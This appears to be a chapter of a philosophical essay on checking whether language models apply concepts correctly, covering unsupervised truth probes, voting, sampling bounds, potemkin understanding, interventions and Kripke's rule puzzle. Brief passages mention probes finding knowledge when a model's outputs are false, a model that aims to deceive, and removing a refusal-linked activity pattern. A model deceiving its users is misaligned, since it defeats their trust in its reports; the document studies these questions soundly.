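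The hypothesis's most distinctive claim is that a clash between judgements makes people less inclined to use the concepts involved. When Shea wrote, he knew of no experiment that had tested this directly. He and his colleagues had found that people prefer to draw general conclusions with concepts they feel confident about, but they had not studied whether contradictions lower that confidence. He proposes an experiment in which researchers first establish which cues a person uses to apply a concept, then present evidence that leads to a contradictory judgement, and then test whether the person relies less on those cues.

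### Searching a network for consistency

Shea points out that a consistency tester would let people learn concepts without a teacher to mark their answers. Machine-learning researchers call this unsupervised learning, and some have tried to use consistency to find out which statements a language model represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues made the first well-known attempt in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and that few other features of a model's activity share this structure.

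They took a yes-or-no question, such as whether the echidna is a monotreme, and wrote it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". They recorded the model's internal activity for each version and subtracted the average for all the "Yes" or all the "No" versions, so that the word itself would not stand out. They then trained a probe to turn each pattern of activity into a probability that the statement was true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". For each question, training minimised

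L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs and equals 0.25 when both are 0.5.

The formula is attractive because it does not include the correct answers, but this is also its weakness. Suppose one probe tracks whether an animal is a monotreme and another tracks whether it lives in Australia.

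| Question: is it a monotreme? | Correct answer | Monotreme probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Australia probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platypus | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Echidna | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Kangaroo | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Hedgehog | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total loss | | 0 | 0 |

For the kangaroo, the Australia probe scores [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0, which is perfect, although its answer is wrong. A probe that reversed every correct answer would also score zero. Burns and colleagues knew that the formula does not determine which side means "true". In their evaluation they used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, but they also described a way to settle it in principle without labels.

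The method still worked fairly well. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, it was right 71.2 per cent of the time, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy did not. The method seemed to have found something that the model represented even when its outputs were false.

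### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem with the Australia probe is general. For any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, however arbitrary, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the formula zero. They also proved that, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, any probe can be turned into another that has exactly the same loss and gives any chosen answers. The consistency of a statement with its negation therefore cannot explain why a probe would find truth rather than something else.

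The proofs show that such probes exist but not that training would find them, so the researchers ran experiments with several models, including Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. In one experiment, which involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent. Many of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' formula instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

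Real data rarely contains such odd words, so another experiment used a more natural prompt, which said at random that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, Alice's opinion had to be inferred. The prompt explained that she always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting points, but almost half of them answered as Alice would for texts about companies and were mostly right about other texts.

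Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same difficulty, even if they use more of the structure of knowledge than just negation. A model that predicts human writing well needs to represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. In the case of PHLOGISTON, a model could represent an eighteenth-century chemist's opinions in detail, and a search for consistency could find those opinions.

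*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by removing prominent distracting features from the activity before training the probe. But it acknowledges that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for agreement across many judgements instead of between a statement and its negation. In their method, called internal coherence maximization, a model labels a whole set of examples so that each label is easy to predict from the others. If D is the set of labelled examples, x_i an example and y_i its label, the score is

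U(D) = α Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

P is the probability the model gives a label after reading the other examples, I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. The count is needed because a model could make labels very predictable by labelling everything "true". The logical rules are simple. For example, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct.

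There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the method searches for one that scores well. It usually starts with eight examples labelled at random. It then picks another example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest, and resolves any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

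The table gives percentages of correct answers on new test items for Llama models, alongside the best results Wen and colleagues obtained with the earlier probe.

| Task | Trained on answer key or human labels | Wen and colleagues' method | Burns and colleagues' probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to sums | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

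The method is compared with training on the correct answers for the first two tasks and with labels from ordinary annotators, which it beat, for the third. It was also about 80 per cent accurate at telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60 per cent for people. The researchers first suspected that they had trained on the answers by mistake, and one of them repeated the work with separate code and a different model. They could not rule out that the Llama models' original training text included the answers to the public tests.

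They also designed a task the method could not do. They decided that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun, and gave the model pairs of poems of which only one did. When asked only which poem was better, the model did no better than chance. Its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun, so making its judgements agree with each other could not lead it to this rule.

The failure shows that the method's successes depended on the model already having the concept and finding it easy to apply. In one comparison, the researchers randomly changed some correct labels until the set was as accurate as the labels the model had produced through the method. The model learned less from the altered set than from its own labels. The researchers suspect this was because its own labels, errors included, fit how it understands the task. A model that had learned from its training text to classify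 hedgehogs as monotremes would presumably find that label easy to predict from the others too.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that fits this reading. It treats the method of Wen and colleagues, debate between models, and repeated self-training as ways of making a model's behaviour more coherent by the standard of the pretrained model. The process is only partly unsupervised when the original training is included, because what the model learned from human text holds its judgements together.

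In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on harder data. They used the probe of Burns and colleagues and a successor to the method of Wen and colleagues that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. One set of political statements could be sorted by accuracy or by whether they leaned left or right. Most methods sorted them by political leaning, the more prominent feature, whichever the prompt specified.

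Some other tests used training examples that were nearly all correct. Others mixed sums with political opinions that have no agreed answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. Combining several unsupervised predictors helped only partly, as did adding some training on easy questions with known answers. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, and truth may be more prominent in newer models, but nothing in the methods ensures that it will be.

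### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two routes to a judgement supports it only if their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one route doesn't make the same error more likely in the other. The routes should still both depend on the animal, or they would agree only by chance.

Suppose two methods of telling whether an animal is a monotreme are each right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the animal. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64 per cent of cases and both wrong in 4 per cent, so when they agree they are right 64/68, or about 94 per cent, of the time. If the second method copies the first, they are still right only 80 per cent of the time when they agree. If it copies in half of all cases and is independent in the rest, the figure is about 86 per cent. An observer who sees only that the methods agree cannot tell which figure applies.

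Millikan specifies that the methods must be independent, and early thermometers show why. Some of the first instruments trapped air above a column of liquid that was open to the atmosphere, so the liquid moved when either the temperature or the air pressure changed. Two of these instruments side by side would agree throughout a storm, and both would be wrong. A sealed mercury thermometer would disagree with them, so agreement between instruments of different construction is stronger evidence that their readings are correct.

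Farquhar and colleagues measured something similar in methods for probing language models. They compared the probe of Burns and colleagues with a standard statistical technique that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activity varies most. If two methods with accuracies a and b made independent errors, they would agree in a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of cases. These two agreed more often than that in every comparison. Some of the extra agreement could arise because certain questions are hard for any method, but the researchers' explanation, that both methods pick up whatever is most prominent, fits the banana experiment well. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either has found the truth.

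### Asking one model many times

A common way to check a chatbot is to ask it the same question repeatedly and take the majority answer. Each answer is a separate random draw, but all the draws come from the same weights, so if the training text contained a mistake, every draw reflects it. Suppose a model wrongly answers "hedgehog" 70 per cent of the time when asked whether the hedgehog or the echidna is the monotreme. The majority of 11 answers will be wrong about 92 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 will almost always be wrong. Sampling more gives a better estimate of what the model tends to say, but no further evidence about which animal is the monotreme.

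As a rough illustration, Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten labels per example and trained Llama models on the majority label, as a comparison for their own method. On common misconceptions, these models were 81.9 per cent accurate, compared with 92.0 per cent for models trained on the correct labels. On sums, they came within three points. Voting should help least with misconceptions, which a model may repeat in every answer because people repeat them. But Wen and colleagues did not report results for single answers, so we can't tell how much the voting contributed.

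Disagreement between samples is more useful than agreement. If a model calls the echidna a monotreme in six answers and denies it in four, we know without consulting another source that some of the answers must be wrong. The model's confidence may then be as unreliable as that of Koriat's participants when their answers varied. Unanimous answers rule out this inconsistency, but the model could still be making the same mistake every time.

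Asking different questions about a concept tests it better than repeating the same question. One could ask the model whether the echidna is a monotreme, and separately ask whether it lays eggs and whether it feeds its young on milk. The answers may rest on different passages, some by anatomists who dissected the animals and others by naturalists who found eggs. If so, their agreement is evidence that they are correct, because the anatomists and the naturalists could have made mistakes independently. But if every passage derives from one encyclopedia, the model has only one source, and we can't tell this from its answers. For PRIME NUMBER, a system can do better still by comparing what it recalls with the output of a program, which a false sentence on a website does not affect.

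### Networks that resemble one another

Agreement between different networks looks more impressive than agreement within one. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and on different kinds of input, such as pictures and text, are converging on the same internal representation of the world. They think this happens because the networks are all modelling the same reality. Olah and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that similar features form in different image networks, after finding a few simple features in several network designs. If these hypotheses are right, networks might agree because their concepts fit the world, just as good thermometers agree because they measure the same temperature.

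The argument works only if the networks are independent, and in important respects they aren't. Language models from rival companies learn from much of the same writing. Image networks learn from photographs people took, mostly of things that interest people and at a scale people can see. More data would not remove this human influence if people had selected all of it with the same interests and instruments. Most of these networks also share basic features of design and training, which may favour some solutions over others. And edge detectors encode almost any photograph so efficiently that we can infer little about concepts like MONOTREME from finding such detectors in many networks.

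Shared text alone could produce convergence. Two networks of quite different design that both learned PHLOGISTON from the same old chemistry books might represent it in closely matching ways, even though phlogiston does not exist. The common cause of the match would be what the chemists wrote.

Agreement between pictures and text is better evidence for a concept than agreement between two bodies of text. A writer can copy a false description of an echidna, but how the animal looks in a photograph doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. Pictures and text would be independent in this respect even though people chose what to photograph. But the advantage depends on the concept, since a grouping based on photographs would more readily put echidnas with hedgehogs than with platypuses, their closer relatives.

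A stronger test would use a source that nobody could have shaped to fit the concept. Suppose a network trained only on unlabelled DNA sequences placed echidnas closer to the platypus than to any other mammal. If a language model also grouped them, the agreement would be good evidence that MONOTREME picks out a real kind. People choose which animals to sequence, but that choice can't make an echidna's DNA resemble a platypus's.

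## Checking a system's concept use from outside

A system that compares its own judgements can only find out whether they agree. A zoologist with an echidna in front of her can more simply compare the system's label with the animal, then repeat this for many animals and count the errors. She can also look inside the network for what produced a label. Where nobody knows the right answer, she can at least test whether the system's answer stays the same when she changes the question in ways that shouldn't affect it.

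### Counting errors

Suppose a curator draws 300 specimens at random from a museum's collection, a zoologist identifies each one, and a model turns out to have labelled all 300 correctly. The model may still make mistakes elsewhere in the collection. If it mislabels a share p of all the specimens, the chance that n independent draws contain no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that this result leaves reasonably open, the curator sets the chance to 5 per cent:

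(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 cases the upper bound is 1 per cent, and with 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence means that if the true error rate were above 1 per cent, fewer than 5 in 100 samples of 300 cases would contain no errors.

The curator's choice of cases matters as much as their number. If only one specimen in a hundred is a monotreme, a random sample of 300 will contain about three. A model that gets all three right might still miss up to 63 per cent of monotremes (the 95 per cent confidence bound, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/3) because the shortcut 3/n works only for larger samples). To check how well the model applies MONOTREME, the curator should draw 300 of the specimens it has labelled "monotreme". If all of those labels are right, she can be 95 per cent confident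 that no more than about 1 per cent of such labels are wrong. To learn how many monotremes the model misses, she needs a separate sample of known monotremes.

The cases must also be independent. She would learn little more from 300 photographs of the same ten animals than from ten photographs. A perfect score also means less if there were many chances to get one. If developers test 20 models on separate samples of 300 specimens, and each model has a true error rate of 1 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will get all 300 right.

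The bound holds only for cases drawn in the same way, and this is its most serious limit. Suppose the only Australian mammals in the museum are monotremes, and all its monotremes are Australian. A model that relies on the word "Australia" would then label all 300 specimens correctly, but it would fail badly on a set of descriptions that all mention Australia. The curator's bound is correct for her museum but doesn't cover those descriptions. This is a practical form of the generality problem, and she can address it only by stating the range of cases she sampled, which excludes any case that no checker can judge.

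### Models that define a concept but misapply it

Teachers usually test whether a pupil understands a concept with a few questions rather than a large random sample of cases. They ask the pupil to define a monotreme and perhaps give an example, and take good answers as evidence of understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and why it may fail for language models. People misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. For instance, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

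Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself. A person who answers the keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model might have an interpretation outside F_h that agrees with f* on S and differs elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. An exam designed for people is a valid test of models if every way that models misunderstand a concept is also a way that people do.

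To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For each concept a model had defined correctly, it then had to say whether an example was an instance, write a new instance under certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an instance. The models classified about 28 per cent of examples wrongly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They failed 40 per cent of the writing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme.

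Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models applied concepts consistently. They asked nine models for instances and non-instances of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query to classify what it had written. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. So some models seem to have no single interpretation of a concept, correct or incorrect.

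A critical online post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study gives no human scores for comparison. Both points are fair. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but examples do not establish a human error rate. The post also complains that the published table doubles the error rate for classification, so that guessing scores 1 and an error rate of 28 per cent appears as 0.55. However, the post's correction also halves the rates for writing and editing, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

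The results by subject raise further doubts about what the errors mean. For psychological biases, the researchers took posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and used the majority view of three psychologists as the correct answer. Two models were wrong 41 per cent of the time on these posts, but some of the errors may reflect hard cases on which psychologists would differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong 31 per cent of the time when classifying the posts but made no mistakes when writing its own examples of biases. In game theory, two models failed every writing task, but a model could understand the concept and still fail to meet the tasks' extra requirements, such as not repeating a number in a payoff table.

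A second, automated test has a similar weakness. Each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers, and the grade differed from the expected one about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But a model can get an answer or a grade wrong because of an arithmetic error, so not every disagreement shows that it misunderstands the concept.

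The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its rates may not hold for 2026 models. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how well models reply to people in a crisis, found a related gap, in that a model can fail to apply a standard it is able to recognise. For each criterion that a model's reply had failed, the researchers showed the model that reply beside one that met the criterion and asked which was better. They also told it the criterion and asked which reply met it. In 85 per cent of the failures, weighted by importance, the model identified the reply that met the criterion but did not prefer it.

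Definitions may also be weaker evidence of understanding than the figure of 94.2 per cent suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that all the models tested accepted 69 of the definitions into which researchers had introduced a fault. Some faults were slight. One definition described a computer system whose interaction resembles human dialogue, but omitted that the interaction is between the user and the system. Many people would accept this definition. In other cases, a model identified the problem in its written reasoning but still accepted the definition.

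A model's ability to define a concept correctly is poor evidence that it will apply the concept well. A model can learn from an encyclopedia that a monotreme is "a mammal that lays eggs" and still label animals as monotremes by whether their descriptions mention Australia. A curator who wants to rely on the model's labels has to test how it labels animals.

### What a probe can read

Behaviour shows that the Australia model goes wrong only when someone happens to include a kangaroo. With access to the network, a checker can look for the cause of a label without waiting for such a case. The usual tool is a probe. To train one for egg-laying, a researcher gives the network many descriptions of animals that she has already sorted into egg-layers and others. For each description she records the activity h at a chosen layer, which is a long list of numbers. A simple probe then computes

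p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the egg-layers and low for the others. The researcher then tests the probe on descriptions that she had set aside. The probe never receives the description itself, so if it succeeds, the activity must carry information about whether the animal lays eggs.

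Carrying information is a weak relation. Goldstein and Levinstein connect probes with a philosophical tradition in which smoke carries information about fire and thermometers carry information about temperature. A network can carry information it never uses. Rubin and colleagues' probe picked out the disturbed sentence more often than chance even when the network's weights were random and it had learned nothing.

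A probe may also detect a different property from the one it is labelled with. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true from false statements by a model's activity, and the probes were highly accurate on their data. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when they added negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that coincided with truth only on the original statements. A probe for MONOTREME would have the same problem if all the monotremes in its training set, and no other animals, were Australian.

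### Changing the activity to test for use

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers change the activity that encodes it and check whether the output changes. Suppose one probe can read egg-laying from the Australia model and another can read whether the description mentions Australia. If erasing the egg-laying information leaves the labels unchanged, the model was not using that information. If erasing the Australia information makes the labels no better than guesses, the model was using it. The researcher should also make a change of similar size unrelated to either property, because any large disturbance might make the labels less accurate.

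In Macar and colleagues' experiment on Gemma3-27B, removing a pattern of activity linked to refusals showed that the pattern had been holding back the model's reports of injected concepts. A probe could have found the pattern, but showing its effect on those reports took an intervention.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses such interventions to say when a pattern of activity represents a property. By her criteria, the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. In her example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state of BERT represents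 parts of speech and can misrepresent them. A researcher could test it by correcting the state and checking whether BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria tie a representation to one task, so we can't use it to explain how the system handles many tasks, which is much of the reason for talking about representations. The paper also argues that misrepresentation should not be among the criteria, because representing something correctly or incorrectly does not on its own explain success or failure. The first objection is a good one, since a curator who finds that a model uses egg-laying to label specimens would want to know whether it also does so when answering visitors' questions. But someone asking about warrant needs Harding's third criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation, because only a state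 that could be false can be a correct judgement.

Herrmann and Levinstein want to identify states that work like beliefs, and so look for an internal marker of which statements are true. They propose four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what researchers read from the marker is mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
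- Coherence: the marker treats a statement and its negation as opposites, gives the same result when someone rephrases a statement, and also works for combinations of statements.
- Uniformity: one method of reading the marker works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the marker in producing its output.

No single criterion is enough. Azaria and Mitchell's probes met the first criterion on their own data but failed once there were negations. Methods that search only for consistency can find someone's opinions instead of the truth. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction of activity that separates true from false could differ between "is" and "is not" statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

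Use is the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that belief. But the same belief can lead to different behaviour. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs but say opposite things.

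They considered replacing accuracy with reasonableness, since a model trained on misleading text might draw sensible conclusions that are false. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why a model succeeds. That choice is sensible for finding beliefs, but it means a state could meet all four criteria without warrant. If a model had such a marker, and it was set to "true" for "the echidna is a monotreme", we would know that the model believed this, but not whether it had learned it from a zoologist's report or a hoax.

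### From features to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw a bolder conclusion from research of this kind. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in seeing connections. Their best example is a feature (a direction in the network's activity) that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge under different descriptions and in different languages, and to pictures of it. Templeton and colleagues checked that nothing else activated it as strongly, to rule out that it was only a feature for bridges or famous landmarks. When they amplified the feature and asked the model which food at McDonald's has the most calories, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

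Beckmann and Queloz count a feature as a basic form of conceptual understanding if it unites many appearances of one thing and the model uses it in its output. They compare this with what Millikan calls same-tracking, the ability to recognise a thing when one meets it again. Training produces such features because distinguishing things helps the model predict text, and the model would not learn a distinction that never helped. For example, a model that has to continue sentences about two bridges does better if it can tell them apart.

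They place two further levels above conceptual understanding. A model understands the state of the world when it connects its features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorised facts with a rule that covers them. Evidence for principled understanding includes networks that at first only memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly do well on new ones. Their internal complexity tends to fall at the same moment, as one would expect if a short rule had replaced a long list. A network that makes this change has a better claim to warrant on new cases, because its answers no longer depend on whether it has seen the question before.

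Beckmann and Queloz stress that such understanding is very different from ours, and they mention doubts about the sparse autoencoder, the tool that finds many of these features. It can pick up statistical artefacts or split one feature into several. Amplifying a feature is also a limited test, because it shows only that the feature can drive the output at an unnatural strength. Removing the feature would show whether the model needs it in ordinary use.

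If we set these doubts aside, the argument gives good reason to think that some models have reusable components that work as concepts, but it does not show that the concepts are adequate. A model trained on eighteenth-century chemistry could have a PHLOGISTON feature that responded to every description of phlogiston, in French or English, responded less strongly to everything else, and made the model keep talking about phlogiston when amplified. To find the fault in that concept, the checker would have to test the chemistry itself, for example by weighing a metal before and after burning it to see whether it gets heavier, even though the theory says it gives off phlogiston.

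### Stability where there is no answer key

Many questions that people ask chatbots have no known correct answer. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to assess a model's recommendation in such cases. They consider choices between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and test how far the model's preference persists as the question changes.

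| Test | Change to the question | Result if the choice first reverses here |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | None; the model answers again several times | No warrant |
| T1 | Same decision in another form, such as the options in reverse order or "worse" for "better" | No warrant |
| T2 | A narrower case, such as engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| T3 | A broader or related case, such as high-school students | Basic warrant |

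A recommendation that never reverses gets strong warrant. The order matters because stability in related cases cannot make up for instability in the original case. Vardi and Sedoc call the record of these results a reliance certificate. In their main trial, the model answered the original question ten more times. Another model then wrote the variations, about four for T1 and eight each for T2 and T3.

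They ran this on 100 questions with seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol got no warrant for 25 of its recommendations and strong warrant for 36. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got no warrant for 81 and strong warrant for 15. The certificate differed from the models' reported confidence. Two models reported 100 per cent confidence in their choice of whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat hall or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both reversed that choice at T0 and T1. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45 per cent confidence in its choice of whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but that choice never changed.

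To test whether the certificates mean anything, Vardi and Sedoc asked people the same questions, with about 21 answers to each, and measured how far the people agreed:

c = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers who chose each option. Stronger certificates went with more agreement for all seven models, and significantly so for six, with correlations among those six between 0.37 and 0.59. But c measures only how lopsided the vote was, so a model that firmly chose the option everybody rejected would support the correlation just as well. Agreement among people is also an imperfect sign of truth. On whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, c was only 0.27, which is what a vote of 14 to 8 would give.

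In a second, more convincing check, experts wrote or reviewed 40 further questions and decided beforehand how much warrant a recommendation on each should have. The certificates matched the experts' category exactly on 30 to 60 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. On questions where the experts had named a better option, every model whose certificate was above "no warrant" had chosen that option.

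A reversal at T0 or T1 is useful evidence against a recommendation, because a model that changes its choice when someone swaps the options has no settled basis for that choice. The absence of reversals is much weaker evidence in its favour. Even if the eight narrower cases were a random sample, which they are not, finding no reversals in them would be compatible with reversals in up to 31 per cent of such cases.

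Vardi and Sedoc take inspiration from the safety condition on knowledge, which requires a belief to stay true in similar situations, but their certificate checks only that the model's choice stays the same. So here too, "warrant" doesn't mean whatever distinguishes a correct judgement from a lucky one. A model that always answers "hedgehog" when asked whether the hedgehog or the echidna is the monotreme could earn strong warrant, even though the correct answer is the echidna. Vardi and Sedoc call such models "stubborn" and advise organisations to look out for any that give firm answers to everything. They also distinguish the certificate from the underlying warrant, which they treat as a property of the recommendation that nobody can observe directly. A manager can learn from a certificate how far a model's preference extends, but needs evidence about laptops and students to judge whether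 the preference is right.

### Whose warrant a check provides

Suppose the curator's 300 labels are all correct. The model's weights have not changed since the day before, and it produces labels in the same way. If warrant depends on how a judgement came about, the labels it produced yesterday are as warranted as those it will produce tomorrow. But the curator now has a reason to rely on the labels.

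The curator's entitlement to rely on a model and the model's own warrant can each exist without the other. A model might label specimens by reading a code that the museum stamps on its monotremes. After 300 correct answers, the curator is entitled to rely on it within that museum, even though its labels aren't based on the animals' features. Another model might reliably detect egg-laying from skeletons, though no one has tested it. An externalist can say that its labels are warranted, but a visitor who doesn't know that it is reliable has no good reason to accept them.

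An internalist might reply that the curator could share the result. If she tells a language model that 300 of its labels were correct, it can cite this record when a visitor asks why anyone should believe it. Norman the clairvoyant would also be better off if someone had kept a record of his accuracy for him. But the model would have its record only by testimony, and by the standard we applied to other reasons, the record would have to control the model's judgements to count as a reason for them. A model that went on labelling as confidently as before after being told that half its labels were wrong would not be basing its judgements on its record. A simple classifier could not use the record at all.

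A check can do more when it affects which system makes the judgements. If a museum tests ten networks and keeps the one that passes, it uses that network because it was accurate, so the network's accuracy in this museum is less of an accident. Retraining a model on the errors that a zoologist finds goes further, because it changes how the model produces its labels. If the zoologist also reviews a sample from every batch and holds back the bad batches, she becomes part of the labelling process. The labels that are released are then more reliable than those the model produces alone, but the added reliability comes from the museum's whole procedure and would be lost if she left.

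A single test of a finished model entitles the user to rely on it within the range of cases tested, but does not add to the warrant of the model's own judgements. The test adds to that warrant only if its result changes the model or helps decide whether people keep using it.

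## What checking cannot settle

A curator who has tested a model on 300 specimens and found every label correct knows how it labels specimens like those. The test doesn't establish that the model has the concept MONOTREME and will go on applying it to new animals, because the model might have any of many other concepts that agree with MONOTREME on the specimens tested.

### Plus, grue and quonotremes

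Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

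Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, and disputes only that the person meant addition by "plus". The choice of 57 is arbitrary, since a sceptic can always define a function that differs from addition only for numbers larger than any a person has added.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had earlier raised a similar puzzle about evidence. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines his invented word "grue" to mean either green and observed before now, or blue and not observed before now. A jeweller who has examined 1,000 emeralds and found them all green has also found them all grue. If she expects the next emerald to be green because the others were, she should apparently also expect it to be grue, which would make it blue.

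MONOTREME has rivals of this kind. One is QUONOTREME, which applies to monotremes first examined before 2030 and to hedgehogs first examined later. A less contrived rival is EGG-LAYING MAMMAL. Zoologists classify animals by descent, so to them monotremes are one branch of the mammal family tree. Early mammals on some other branches probably laid eggs too. A pupil whose textbook defined monotremes as mammals that lay eggs would agree with a zoologist about every living animal but disagree about some fossils.

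| Animal | MONOTREME | EGG-LAYING MAMMAL | QUONOTREME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echidna first examined in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hedgehog first examined in 2026 | No | No | No |
| Fossil egg-layer from another branch | No | Yes | No |
| Echidna first examined in 2031 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hedgehog first examined in 2031 | No | No | Yes |

### Which concept it is, and how anyone could know

Which concept the model has is a question of fact, separate from how the curator could find out. Goodman's puzzle is about how to find out. He assumes the next emerald has some colour and asks why the emeralds seen so far should support one prediction about it and not the other. The curator has the same difficulty with QUONOTREME. Her 3/n bound on the model's errors doesn't help, because no sample she draws in 2026 can include an animal first examined in 2031. But she can wait until 2031 to check, and she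 can test for EGG-LAYING MAMMAL today by showing the model a description of the right fossil.

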